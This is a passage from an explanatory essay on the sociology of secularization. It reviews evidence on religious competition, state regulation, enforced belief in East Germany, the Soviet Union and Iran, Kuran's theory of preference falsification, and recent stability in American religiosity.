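Chaves and Gorski collected all 193 analyses that the dispute had produced by 2001, from 26 articles and chapters. They found a significant positive relationship between diversity and participation in 60, a significant negative one in 86, and no significant relationship in 47. Many of the positive results concerned participation in a single denomination, such as the Methodists, which could grow in diverse places while religion as a whole shrank. Others depended on a control like Finke and Stark's. Support for the market model kept shrinking as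 they excluded such cases from both the positive and the negative results.

| Analyses included | Number | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 193 | 31% | 45% | 24% |
| Total religious participation only | 116 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Also known to be free of the problem with controls | 93 | 12% | 60% | 28% |

The last row contains only 11 positive results, which came from four settings: New York State in 1865, Wales in 1851, modern Sweden and the 300 least populated counties in the United States. Negative and null results also outnumbered positive ones in studies of towns and cities, although market theorists had argued that religious markets are local and that counties were too large to show the effect.

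### Three towns

A year later the count hardly mattered, because Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002) showed in *Religious pluralism and participation* that the index and the participation rate are mathematically connected, which produces correlations even if diversity has no effect on anyone. Researchers calculate both figures from the sizes of the religious groups, so anything that changes the size of a group changes both.

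Three imaginary towns illustrate the problem. Each has three religious groups, and everyone else has no religion. The groups differ in size only because of where immigrants happened to settle, and nobody's faith depends on how many other faiths there are.

| Town | Size of each group (% of population) | Adherence | Diversity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 30% | .67 |
| B | 50, 10, 10 | 70% | .45 |
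| C | 50, 5, 5 | 60% | .29 |

In town B, for example, the religious people make up 70% of the population. The largest group has 50/70 of them, or .714, and the other two have 10/70 each, or .143. The squares of these shares add up to .55, so the index is .45.

Diversity has no effect on religiousness in any of the towns, but a researcher who compared only two of them could wrongly conclude that it does. Town B and town A would seem to support Berger, because the more diverse of the two is much less religious, while a comparison of B and C might lead the researcher to side with Stark and Finke, because there the more diverse town is more religious. The sign of the correlation depends only on which groups differ in size, and these are the largest group between A and B and the small groups between B and C.

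Whenever a group grows by recruiting people with no religion, adherence rises. Under the formula, diversity also rises if the group's share of religious people is smaller than the sum of all the squared shares, and falls if it is larger. In town B that sum is .55. Growth in the largest group, whose share is .71, would therefore reduce diversity, while growth in any of the small groups, each with a share of .14, would increase it. Diversity and adherence will thus tend to correlate negatively across places that differ mostly in the size of a dominant church, and positively across places that differ mostly in the size of minorities.

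This explains the 1906 results. Catholics were the largest group in many cities, and their numbers varied widely between cities, as the largest group does between towns A and B. The simple correlation was therefore negative. Controlling for the percentage of Catholics in effect compares cities with equal Catholic shares, like towns B and C. The remaining variation came from smaller groups, so the relationship turned positive. Olson had already shown the problem with this control in 1999. He grouped moderate Protestants, Jews and Mormons, who have nothing special in common, into an invented denomination and found that controlling for its size also made the relationship positive.

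The 2002 paper showed that even correlations without such a control were suspect. Results from several frequently cited studies were close to what the arithmetic alone would produce. Voas and colleagues concluded that researchers should abandon almost all the earlier findings, positive and negative. This conclusion also applies to the last row of Chaves and Gorski's count, because they had removed only the results that a control had distorted. The negative results, though in the majority, were therefore no better evidence for Berger than the positive results were for the market model.

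### After the proof

Supporters of the market model responded partly by treating diversity as something to explain. In *Pluralism as Outcome*, Scheitle and Finke (2009) argue that the number of religious groups in a free market depends on how varied people's preferences are and how many potential members live nearby. The thirteen colonies had about 30 or 40 religious groups in 1776. The Census Office counted 143 in 1890, and its successor counted 213 in 1926, after the population had grown much larger and more mixed. Scheitle and Finke expect diversity to affect participation only where it falls short of what people's preferences would support, for instance because a government keeps some groups out.

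This revision is sensible, but it gives up the claim Finke and Stark originally set out to show, that the more diverse of two American cities will be more religious. There is no reason to expect that difference if a free market already supplies as much variety as people want. The revised model needs evidence from places where governments restrict religion or have stopped doing so.

McBride reached a related conclusion with a game in which churches choose how strict to be and people join the church closest to their own taste. In this game, the correlation between diversity and participation can be positive or negative, depending on how population and demand for religion vary from place to place. For example, a larger population can support more churches. If larger towns also happen to have keener believers, diversity and participation will rise together, though neither causes the other. So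 simple comparisons between places would not settle the dispute, even with an index free of the arithmetical flaw.

Voas and colleagues had recommended the better method of following the same places over time. Suppose two counties have the same rate of religious participation in 1980, but one is more diverse. The researcher checks which county has the lower rate in 1990. The arithmetic links diversity to participation at the same date, and the two counties began with equal rates, so a later difference needs another explanation.

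Stolz reports that Özgecan Koçak and Glenn Carroll used this approach on American cities around 1900 and found that diversity reduced church membership. The most thorough study is *Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets?* (2020), in which Olson and colleagues used counts of religious membership for every US county in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. Counties with greater diversity later had larger declines in participation. The effect was large and persisted when the researchers changed the control variables and the measure of diversity.

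*Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* found the opposite in the same kind of data. It compared each county with itself in 1980 and 1990 and found that participation rose where diversity rose. But the two surveys covered different denominations, and the paper explains that this alone could create a false positive result. If the second survey includes a small denomination that the first left out, a county appears to become both more religious and more diverse even though nobody there has changed religion. The study also relates changes in participation and diversity over the same decade, so it is more exposed to the arithmetical link between them than a study of later change is.

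The best evidence therefore supports Berger's prediction over the market model's, at least in the United States, but its support for his mechanism is less clear. Diverse counties may differ from others in ways the controls missed, such as how many newcomers they attract, and people who move often may lose touch with a church for reasons unrelated to rival beliefs. The county data also record only membership, so they can't show whether people became less certain of their beliefs.

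The pattern also doesn't obviously extend to whole countries. *International religious diversity ranked* (Randall 2026) reports a Pew study that places sub-Saharan Africa among the most religiously diverse regions and the Middle East and North Africa among the least, yet both are very religious. Diversity may matter only after other changes have given people a reason to leave their religion, or it may matter only where people of different religions mix, but nobody has followed African districts over time as Olson followed American counties.

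### State churches and Swiss cantons

With the diversity index in doubt, several researchers turned to government regulation as a measure of competition. This suits the theory better in some ways, since the theory held that regulation made monopolies lazy. But regulation can also help religion. A state that favours one church may leave some people without a religion they like, yet it may also require religious education, give believers better access to jobs, or shield them from other views.

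Results have been mixed. Jonathan Fox and Ephraim Tabory, whose measure of government involvement Stolz considers the most sophisticated, ran 72 regressions and found that involvement was associated with lower religiosity in 14 of them, all of which concerned practice rather than belief. If the regressions were independent, chance would produce about four significant results at the usual 5% level, so there may be a real effect on attendance. But many of the regressions overlap, and a country's wealth, religious tradition and communist past explained much more of the variation than government involvement did.

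Switzerland allows a cleaner comparison, because its cantons regulate religion differently but share a national government and much of their history. If state support makes clergy lazy, congregations should be duller and residents less religious in cantons with privileged churches. Stolz and Chaves found no effect of regulation on either congregations or individuals, which is a serious problem for the theory.

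The direction of causation is also uncertain. The market model assumes that deregulation leads to diversity, but Chaves and Gorski cite research on Canada suggesting that governments sometimes withdrew support from established churches because the population had already become diverse. In that case, a country can have an open religious market and falling church attendance without one causing the other.

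Becker and colleagues are more sympathetic to the supply side. They suggest that state involvement may matter more than diversity for the vitality of religious organizations, and cite work by Rachel McCleary and Robert Barro arguing that heavy regulation suppresses innovation. That could be true of organizations but not of a population's total religiosity. Stolz concludes that ordinary regulation is not among the main causes of secularization and that reducing it does not revive religion. He makes an exception for outright repression, such as by communist governments, which secularized some countries very quickly.

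### Shops, football and good weather

Market theorists concentrated on competition between churches, but a church also competes with everything else people could do on a Sunday. Stolz distinguishes benefits that only religions offer, such as the promise of eternal life, from those that secular sources also provide, such as company from clubs, counselling from therapists, and help for the poor from the welfare state.

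The best evidence comes from the repeal of Sunday trading laws in the United States. All thirteen colonies restricted work or commerce on Sundays, and in the mid-twentieth century many states still banned most shops from opening. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld these "blue laws" but left room for challenges to their many irrational distinctions between goods. In Arkansas, for example, shops could sell film and flashbulbs on a Sunday but not cameras. Most states repealed their laws over the following decades.

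In *The Church vs. the Mall*, Gruber and Hungerman (2006) used the different dates on which states repealed laws restricting Sunday shopping to test how new competition affects churches. They included only states where they could identify a clear change at a known time. After repeal, people attended services less, especially those who had attended relatively often. Donations to churches fell, but donations to other charities did not. Church spending also fell, according to about 40 years of budgets from four large Christian denominations.

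Gruber and Hungerman checked whether states repealed their laws because people were already losing interest in church. They found no decline before repeal that could explain their results. The reasons for repeal also varied widely. Some states acted after a court ruling, Texas acted partly under pressure from retailers, and a former governor played a large part in South Carolina. This variety makes it less likely that a hidden religious trend lay behind all the repeals.

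*Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?*, a later paper by Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman (2015), put the fall in attendance at 5%. If that applied evenly, a state where 20% of people attended in a typical week would drop to 19%. In *Blue Law Special*, Hungerman told Christianity Today that people were not "quitting whole hog". Weekly attenders might start to come monthly, and monthly attenders might come only at Christmas and Easter. Sunday shopping therefore explains a small part of religious decline, and that part concerns practice more than identity.

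Even so, the result is awkward for the market model, because Sunday laws were a form of state regulation that kept people in church by restricting churches' secular rivals. McBride's analysis allows for this by separating rules that keep out new religions, which should reduce diversity, from rules that restrict secular activities, which can increase participation. Studies that combine both kinds of rule in one measure of regulation may find no effect because the two partly cancel out.

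Other researchers have linked lower attendance to leisure opportunities, American football and good weather. Stolz and Tanner analysed a survey of Australian pastors, who reported more competition from secular activities and worldly attitudes than from other congregations.

Most of this evidence is weaker than the evidence on Sunday trading. Leisure facilities may draw people out of church, or they may spread because people who have stopped going want something else to do. The secular-competition explanation also has to be consistent with the finding that adults mostly stay about as religious as they were when young. Stolz suggests that competition works largely through upbringing, because children with other things to do resist religious instruction.

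### What competition does change

Competition affects which religion people follow. Becker and colleagues describe a study of 40 countries by Barro and others, which found that people changed religion more often where there was more religious diversity and less often where governments restricted conversion. Conversion rates were not correlated with how religious a country was. Another study found that a television channel broadcasting Pentecostal content accounted for up to 30% of conversions from Catholicism to Pentecostalism in Brazil. As the market theorists said, energetic religious groups can win members from complacent ones, but this can happen without making the whole population more religious.

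A second finding that survives is that religious groups tend to have more committed members where they are a smaller part of the population. Lutherans give more money and attend more regularly in Alabama, where they are scarce, than in Minnesota, where they are common. Stark and Finke argued that this is because leaders of small groups have to work harder. Olson (2008) tested this explanation in *Why Do Small Religious Groups Have More Committed Members?* and found that ministers in areas where their denomination was small worked the same average hours as ministers elsewhere, and that their congregations ran no more recruitment programmes.

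Olson's alternative explanation is turnover. Members of a small group have more friends and potential spouses outside it, so more of them leave and more outsiders join. Those who leave tend to be the least committed and those who join tend to be keen, so average commitment rises even if no individual becomes more devout.

In a hypothetical congregation of 100, 50 members give $1,000 a year and 50 give $200, an average of $600. If 20 of the less generous members leave and 5 newcomers who give $1,000 join, the average rises to about $718, although the congregation shrinks to 85.

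This may also explain how small religious groups can have more devout members but lower participation. Liberty's *Say Again* describes a study in which Gruber found that religious participation was higher where more people nearby shared a religion. If less committed people drift away when their group is small, the remaining members will be more devout on average, but a smaller share of those raised in the religion will take part.

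Olson also observes that Stark and Finke never clearly defined competition, although their theory depends on it. Diversity, regulation and group size each served as measures of competition at different times, so a prediction could fail on one measure and leave the others untested.

Finke and Stark later proposed a narrower version of the model, in which going from no religious choice to some makes a difference but adding more brings little further gain. Chaves and Gorski find this plausible. If it is right, a complete monopoly leaves some people unserved, but the model could not explain differences within the United States, where almost every area already has some choice. Competition would also do little to help a dominant value system, because the first rivals might bring new people into religious life while ending the agreement that made the old creed dominant.

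## Belief enforced or suppressed by the state

Some governments have gone much further than funding a church or restricting its rivals. The Soviet Union shot priests and closed most of its churches. East Germany made it hard to get into university without taking part in a secular ceremony, and since the early 1980s Iran has punished women for showing their hair.

### Compliance, profession and conviction

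Compliance means doing what a creed requires, such as wearing a headscarf or marching on May Day. Profession means telling others that one accepts the creed, and conviction means accepting it in private. A government can reward or punish compliance and profession because officials can see and hear them. It can influence conviction only indirectly, mostly through what children learn.

In a 1978 essay, the Czech playwright Václav Havel illustrated the difference between displaying a belief and holding it. He described a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer has no opinion about the workers of the world. He displays the sign because he could get into trouble if he didn't, and his customers, who have similar signs in their own offices, hardly notice it.

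If the theory of credibility-enhancing displays is right, enforcement may even make conviction harder to pass on, because children find it harder to tell which adults are sincere. Suppose a girl thinks there is a 50% chance that her father believes. If 90% of believers and 20% of unbelievers attend worship without any pressure, seeing him attend raises that chance to 82% (90 out of 110). If the state punishes absence, and all believers and 95% of unbelievers attend, seeing him there raises it only to 51%. Persecution has the opposite effect, because a parent who risks a career to go to church is probably sincere, though fewer children have a parent who attends.

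### Confirmation and the Jugendweihe

Germany offers the best comparison, because armies, not religious differences, set the border between East and West. In 1950 more than nine in ten people on each side belonged to a church. The East was more Protestant, and church attendance was already low in parts of it before the war, but the two halves were still far more alike than most pairs of countries.

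East Germany's main instrument for suppressing religion was the Jugendweihe, a secular coming-of-age ceremony for 14-year-olds. Freethinkers had invented it in the nineteenth century as an alternative to confirmation, in which young Protestants affirm their faith at about the same age. The ruling party revived it in 1954 and added a pledge to socialism. Protestant churches at first refused to confirm anyone who took part, so families had to choose between the two ceremonies. A child who skipped the Jugendweihe could lose a place at the schools that led to university.

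Just under a fifth of the age group took part in 1955, and about 80% did in 1959. Over roughly the same years, confirmation fell from about three-quarters of the age group to about a third. Stolz reports that every other indicator of religiosity also fell extremely fast, and considers it beyond doubt, on both historical and statistical grounds, that the policy was the cause. West Germany had no such policy, and religion there declined at the pace the secular-transition model predicts.

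Most of the parents who switched had been confirmed themselves. They can hardly have suddenly lost their faith in the late 1950s, so the early figures mainly reflect compliance. Beliefs changed later, as their children grew up without religious instruction and had children of their own. By 1990 about two-thirds of East Germans belonged to no church, compared with well under a fifth of West Germans.

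Religion did not return to eastern Germany after the state pressure ended. In a 2008 survey of 30 countries, eastern Germany had the highest share of people who said they did not believe in God, 52%. This is hard to explain with the religious-market model, which predicts that religion will recover when a state stops suppressing it. The churches also had an unusually good opportunity to attract members, because they had sheltered the opposition in 1989, and the demonstrations that brought down the government began after prayers at a Leipzig church. East Germans were grateful for the shelter, but most did not join a church.

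The most likely reason is that few parents had a religion to pass on. Most East Germans under 40 had grown up without one, and Stolz compares religion to a language they had never learned. The sociologist Monika Wohlrab-Sahr and her colleagues interviewed three generations of East German families and concluded that many people had also come to believe for themselves that religion was incompatible with science, and kept that view after the state stopped requiring it.

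The Jugendweihe survived, but it lost the pledge and, almost at once, the socialism it was meant to instil. The state had imposed the ceremony, but within two generations it had become a family tradition. Tens of thousands of teenagers still take part each year, largely because their parents did.

### Why Russia went the other way

The Soviet Union attacked religion earlier and more violently than East Germany did, but achieved less. In the 1937 census, after two decades of arrests, church closures and atheist propaganda, Stalin's government asked people whether they were believers. About 57% of those aged 16 and over said yes, even though the terror was at its height, and the government suppressed the census. In *The Plot to Kill God* (2008), the American sociologist Paul Froese argued that the campaign destroyed religious institutions but never won most people over to atheism. Many older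 citizens kept their beliefs, and some younger ones became believers despite an entirely Soviet education.

Religious identification then rose sharply. According to Pew Research Center, 31% of Russians called themselves Orthodox Christians in 1991 and 72% did in 2008, while the share with no religion fell from 61% to 18%. The share attending services at least monthly rose only from 2% to 7%.

Some of the rise in Orthodox affiliation was probably belief that people had hidden, but most of it came after 1991, by which time Russians could admit to a religion with little risk. Many of the new Orthodox Christians seem to have adopted an identity, or returned to one their grandparents had, without taking up the practice. Identity is usually the last part of religion that people drop, and it was also the easiest part for Russians to take back.

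Stolz and colleagues, who used age gaps to study religious decline, found that in Russia, Serbia, Georgia, Tajikistan and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim traditions, younger adults are about as religious as older ones and sometimes more so. The proposed explanation is that communist governments pushed religiosity below the level it would otherwise have had, and that a nationalist and religious revival followed. Catholic and Protestant countries such as Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic also experienced repression but had no important revival, and they fit the ordinary pattern of decline reasonably well.

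National identity could explain the difference. After 1991, Russians had lost an empire and an official ideology, and Orthodoxy offered them an older national identity. In a later Pew survey, 57% of Russians said that being Orthodox was important to being truly Russian. A 1997 law recognized the Church's special role in the country's history, and later governments promoted it. East Germans had no similar need for Protestantism, because they wanted to be Germans like those in the West, many of whom were Catholic and growing less religious. Czech nationalists had long associated Catholicism with Austrian rule.

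Poland complicates this account, because few countries link religion and nationality more closely. It had no revival, probably because its Church had never lost its people, and it now has one of the world's largest gaps in churchgoing between young and old. So a national religion may recover after repression and still be vulnerable to ordinary secularization. Stolz and colleagues say they arrived at their explanation after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if Russians born since about 2000, who were too young for the revival of the 1990s, turned out less religious than their parents.

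### The erosion of official communism

Marxism-Leninism, the Soviet Union's official doctrine, held that history leads through class struggle to a communist society, and that the Communist Party knows how to get there. Schools, courts, newspapers and factories operated on the assumption that it was true, and nearly everyone professed it. It was a dominant value system without a god, and it lost its dominance within about 70 years.

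Evidence on how many people believed in the official Soviet ideology is patchy, because honest polling was impossible. In 1950 and 1951, Harvard researchers interviewed Soviet refugees and found that many still approved of state-owned heavy industry and free medical care, though most hated the regime. About 30 years later, the Soviet Interview Project questioned nearly 2,800 emigrants to the United States. Younger people were less satisfied with Soviet life than those who had grown up under Stalin, although their living conditions had been better. Emigrants may be more discontented than the people who stayed, but that doesn't explain why the younger ones were less satisfied than the older ones.

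In East Germany, a state institute in Leipzig gave young people anonymous questionnaires for years, and the party kept the results secret. Nearly half of trainees identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism in 1975, but only about one in ten did by the spring of 1989, before any mass demonstration.

One weakness of the creed was that people could check its promises. The party programme of 1961 announced that the Soviet Union would largely have built communism by 1980. Anyone queuing for meat that year could see that it had not, whereas a congregation cannot check whether heaven exists. In *The House of Government* (2017), a study of the Bolshevik elite, the historian Yuri Slezkine argued that the creed was also weak because the first revolutionaries, who had the fervour of a religious sect, never worked out how to pass it on within the family. Their children read Pushkin and Tolstoy and grew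 up as loyal Soviet citizens, without their parents' faith.

In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, describes how late Soviet speeches and slogans became fixed formulas. After Stalin's death, nobody had the authority to reinterpret the doctrine, so officials copied the wording of earlier texts ever more exactly. At meetings of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, members read books under the table and raised their hands when asked who was in favour. Hardly anyone considered what the resolution said, but the vote mattered because it kept the organization running and left members free to do other things.

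Many of these people valued equality, education and selfless work, which they thought of as socialist values, and found both dissidents and zealous activists tiresome. Yurchak did not conclude that they were secret dissidents. One young Komsomol secretary treated some of his duties as empty formality but worked hard at others that he thought did some good. In Yurchak's account, people could go through the rituals without believing their literal content or feeling like liars. He relied on interviews, diaries and letters, mostly from educated people in cities, so his book can't show how common this attitude was.

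### Ten people and a revolution

Timur Kuran, a Turkish-American economist, studied people who hold one view and express another, a group Yurchak thought others had overestimated. He called this preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe fell so suddenly.

In Kuran's theory, people suffer psychologically when they hide their views but risk punishment when they express them. The risk falls as more people speak out. In a simplified version, a person protests once the share of people already protesting, S, is large enough that the expected punishment, p(S), is less than d, the pain that person feels from staying silent. The smallest such share is the person's threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0% protests even if no one else does, and someone with a threshold of 100% never protests.

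Kuran imagined a society of ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests, so 10% of the society is protesting. Everyone else needs to see at least 20% before joining, so nobody follows. Now suppose a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. The first protester is now enough to bring out the second. Two protesters make 20%, which brings out the third, three bring out the fourth, and so on until nine people are in the street.

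| Thresholds (%) | Average | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |

In the last row the second person has had the same bad experience, but the third has a threshold of 30% instead of 20%, and the protest stops at two people. If all ten people had a threshold of 10%, they would all be close to revolt, but nobody would start. Averages are therefore almost useless for predicting a revolt. Even a perfect survey of discontent could not distinguish a stable society from one about to collapse unless it also showed the exact distribution of thresholds.

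Observers see only public behaviour, so they underestimate how many people would join a protest. Governments have the same problem, since their citizens lie to them too. People may not know how large a protest would have to be for them to join until it happens. Kuran cited a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and 5% said they had expected it. After a government falls, its former supporters have reason to claim that they always opposed it, which makes the collapse look inevitable.

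The Leipzig demonstrations fit the model well. Several thousand people marched on 25 September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand within another month. The evening of 9 October was probably decisive, because the police did not shoot and everyone watching could conclude that marching was less dangerous than they had thought.

Critics object that the model can be made to fit any outcome. Nobody measured the thresholds before 1989, so a researcher can always choose thresholds that would have produced what happened. Kuran accepted that his theory could not be used to predict when a revolution would occur, and he took it to imply that revolutions would keep surprising people. This prediction is weak, because many other theories are also of little use for forecasting revolutions. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained Leipzig differently. In her model, people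 learn how bad the government is from the size and moderation of a crowd, so protests change private opinions as well as revealing them. Both models are consistent with crowds that grow week by week.

The historian Stephen Kotkin put more weight on the rulers. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), he argued that eastern Europe outside Poland had little organized opposition and that bankrupt party elites gave up. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send Soviet troops was also public knowledge. Kuran's model can treat this refusal as lowering everyone's threshold at once, but then a visible change in Moscow explains much of the collapse, leaving less for hidden preferences to explain.

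The secret Leipzig surveys are better evidence for Kuran's account than the crowds are, because researchers collected them before the crowds gathered. They suggest that conviction declined over about 15 years while nearly everyone kept professing the creed, and that public profession then collapsed within weeks. Belief in an enforced creed can erode as gradually as belief in a freely held one, even when nobody outside a secret institute can see it happening.

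### Iran and the question of who is lying

Iran's 1979 constitution put Shia clergy at the head of the state. The country's census counts 99.5% of the population as Muslim, but according to *Iran's secular shift* in The Conversation, this figure hides the state's hostility to unbelief and conversion. Surveys of individual Iranians disagree widely.

The lowest estimates of religiosity come from GAMAAN, a research foundation in the Netherlands that surveys Iranians anonymously online. In its *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020), 32% of respondents called themselves Shia Muslims, 22% chose "none" and 9% atheist. Some 78% believed in God but only 37% in life after death, and 60% said they did not pray. About 47% had gone from religious to non-religious during their lives, and 6% from non-religious to religious. *The secular-religious divide in Iran* (Maleki and Tamimi Arab, 2024) combined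 this survey with two later ones and found that about half of respondents chose a label such as atheist, spiritual or believing in God without religion.

The newest figures come from June 2026, after mass protests, a violent crackdown and a 39-day war with the United States and Israel. In *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, Maleki (2026) repeated four questions that World Values Survey interviewers had asked Iranians at home in 2020.

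| "Very important" in my life | Face to face, 2020 | Anonymous online, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.9% | 88.9% |
| Work | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| Friends | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Religion | 69.4% | 22.2% |

The share calling religion "not at all important" was 4.2% in the first survey and 42.9% in the second. Maleki argues that the samples must be comparable, since their answers agree on harmless subjects, and that people misreport their views on a sensitive subject like religion to an interviewer. The surveys are also six eventful years apart, but that can't explain the whole gap, because GAMAAN's results were already far from the World Values Survey's in 2020.

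The similar answers about family and work are weaker support than they seem, because devout and secular Iranians probably value their jobs about equally. A sample with far too many secular people would still get that question right. In *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?*, Carl (2026) makes the main objection, which is that GAMAAN recruits through social media and censorship-evasion software and therefore reaches too many dissidents. About 97% of the 2026 respondents came through one such tool, Psiphon. Before weighting, 77% were men, 68% had been to university and only 8% were under 30, an age group that makes up 28% of the population GAMAAN wanted to describe.

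GAMAAN corrects for this by weighting, so that each respondent under 30 counts about three and a half times. Weighting reduces the statistical precision of the 31,450 answers to that of about 6,200. It also can't correct for differences in who responds within each group. If Iranians who consider religion unimportant were three times as likely to answer as others of the same age, sex and education, a true share of 20% would appear as 43%, almost exactly what the survey found.

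GAMAAN responds that these tools are commonplace in Iran. Maleki cites figures showing that 85% of Iranians use the internet and 84% of those users evade the filters, or about 71% of the population. *VPN sampling* argues that recruiting through such a widely used tool comes close to random sampling while keeping people anonymous. This is a good answer to the claim that only dissidents use Psiphon, but it does less to address which users choose to fill in a political questionnaire.

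Anonymous answers need interpretation too. About 8% of the 2020 respondents called themselves Zoroastrians, followers of Iran's main religion before Islam, many times more than scholars of the religion record. Stausberg, Tamimi Arab and Maleki concluded in *Survey Zoroastrians* (2023) that these respondents were using the survey to express pride in an older Iranian civilization. People can also remain afraid to answer online. When GAMAAN asked in 2026 whether people had joined that January's protests, a quarter said they did not know or preferred not to answer.

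### What people told the government

Telephone polls show a more religious country. The University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) has polled about 1,000 Iranians at a time since 2014. CISSM's *The Raisi Period* (2024) reports that 42% wanted policymakers to take religious teachings into account "a lot" and another 34% "somewhat", and that these shares had hardly changed in ten years. In 2023 only 16% agreed that another form of government should replace the Islamic Republic.

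CISSM's *Methodological Note to “Trump’s Regime Change Fantasies Never Stood a Chance”* (2026) defends these polls against the objection that people are afraid to answer honestly. Only 3.1% of respondents in 2021 gave answers fully in line with the government's positions, and the results came within four points of Gallup's on major issues. But people who complain openly about prices could still lie about their religious beliefs, and Gallup used similar methods, so fear would have distorted both polls in the same way.

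Carl cites a CISSM list experiment as further evidence that respondents answer honestly. One random group hears a list of harmless statements, and another hears the same list with a sensitive one added. People say only how many they agree with, which keeps their individual answers hidden, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who accept the sensitive statement. This share was only slightly higher than when interviewers asked directly. However, the sensitive statement was a forecast that Iran's system of government *will* change, and people who hide a wish for change might not bother to hide a forecast.

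The most informative survey is one that the Iranian government conducted but did not publish. *Official Government Poll*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, describes its results, which were leaked to BBC Persian in 2024. The writer Siyavash Shahabi reports that the Ministry of Culture interviewed 15,878 people face to face in late 2023, and compares their answers with those from 2015.

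| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prays always or most of the time | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Never prays | 3.1% | 22.2% |
| Never fasts | 5.1% | 27.4% |
| Believes deeds are judged after death | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| Wants religion separate from politics | 30.7% | 72.9% |

Respondents were speaking to a government interviewer a year after the state had crushed protests against the compulsory headscarf, so they had good reason to sound devout. More than a fifth still said they never pray, which is strong evidence that many don't. Practice also fell much further than belief in judgement after death, as it has in countries where nobody enforces religion.

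The jump in support for separating religion from politics should be interpreted more cautiously. In 2015 a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, but in 2023 fewer than 5% did. Neutral answers also dropped sharply on other questions, which suggests that the interviewers may have stopped offering or encouraging them. Among people who took a side, support still rose from 46% to 76%, a very large change. Khazrai (2026), in *The relevance of religion and government in Iran*, also notes how far the result departs from earlier rounds.

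Preference falsification affects the trend as well as the totals. If Iranians became less afraid between 2015 and 2023, some of those who newly admitted to not praying had stopped long before. The state's survey can't separate people who lost their faith from those who became less afraid to admit they don't pray, and the second group may be more dangerous to the government. CISSM found a hint of this in 2023. Among the 24% who thought other Iranians were afraid to voice political opinions, 43% wanted a different form of government, and CISSM infers that they believe a silent majority agrees with them. In Kuran's model, people need less courage to speak out when they expect others to join them.

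An experiment could settle much of the dispute over methods. Researchers would draw one random sample, assign half to an interviewer and half to an anonymous questionnaire, and ask both the same questions in the same week. The people answering would then differ much less between the two methods, so most of the remaining gap would come from what people are willing to say. The experiment would not show whether enforcement caused Iran's religious decline, because Iranians also became richer, more urban and far better educated after 1979, and Iran, unlike divided Germany, has no part where the state left religion alone to use as a comparison.

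## Where religion has held steady or revived

Religion in the United States has hardly shrunk since about 2020, and British newspapers recently reported that young people were returning to church. Israel's ultra-Orthodox population is growing by about 4% a year. Pentecostalism has won tens of millions of converts, and from the 1970s Islam became more prominent in public life in many countries. Defenders of the secular transition have to explain all these cases, and they explain some much better than others.

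### The American plateau

In 2026, 70% of American adults identified with a religion, compared with 71% in 2020 (Christianity Daily, *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion*, 2026). The figures come from Pew surveys of randomly chosen addresses, with response rates near 30%, far higher than in most polls. Daily prayer has also held steady, at 47% (Brumley, *Religious observance in US 'stable,' combined research says*, 2026). The share who had attended a service in person in the past month rose from 13% in 2021 to 34%. That is the highest share Pew has recorded, but Pew only began tracking this measure in July 2020, when many churches were closed.

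The results for young adults are mixed. Among people aged about 18 to 22, 41% attend religious services at least monthly, compared with 33% of all adults. Only 27% of those aged about 23 to 26 do. According to Catholic Standard's *Pew*, the younger group is no more religious than people that age were in 2014, and much less religious than they were in 2007. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any birth cohort Pew can follow has become more religious in recent years.

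High attendance among the youngest adults has faded before. In 2007, 52% of them attended religious services monthly, compared with 49% of those a few years older, according to Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America*. By 2014 the younger group had fallen clearly behind. More than half of Americans aged 18 to 24 live with their parents, so many may keep going to church only until they move out.

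A plateau can be consistent with cohort replacement, even though young adults are still much less religious than old ones, because replacement is slow. In 2025, 83% of the oldest adults had a religion, compared with 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002. A little over 1% of American adults die each year, or about 7% in six years. If the 7% who die were 83% religious and the young adults who replace them are 55% religious, the national share falls by 7% of the 28-point gap, or about two points. That would have taken affiliation from 71% to 69%. The actual figure was 70%, and surveys of this kind can't reliably detect a one-point difference.

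The plateau is roughly what we would expect if adults stopped leaving religion while cohort replacement continued. Pew's figures for individual cohorts fit this, since affiliation fell by only one point among the oldest adults and two points among the younger group between 2020 and 2025. In the 2010s, the unaffiliated share rose much faster than replacement at this rate could explain, so many adults must also have been leaving religion.

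Three future readings would help to show whether the decline has ended or only slowed:

- **National affiliation in the mid-2030s.** Replacement alone should lower it to about 67%. If it is still 70%, something is offsetting the deaths of older believers, such as religious immigrants or adults becoming more religious.
- **Attendance among people born between 2004 and 2008, once they reach their late twenties.** If about 40% still attend monthly, they will have broken the pattern of earlier cohorts. If the figure is nearer 27%, they were probably following their parents.
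- **Affiliation among new adults.** Among people aged 18 to 24 it was 74% in 2007, 63% in 2014 and 56% in 2023–24. It doesn't have to return to 83% to suggest a change, but it has to stop falling.

### The "Quiet Revival" in Britain

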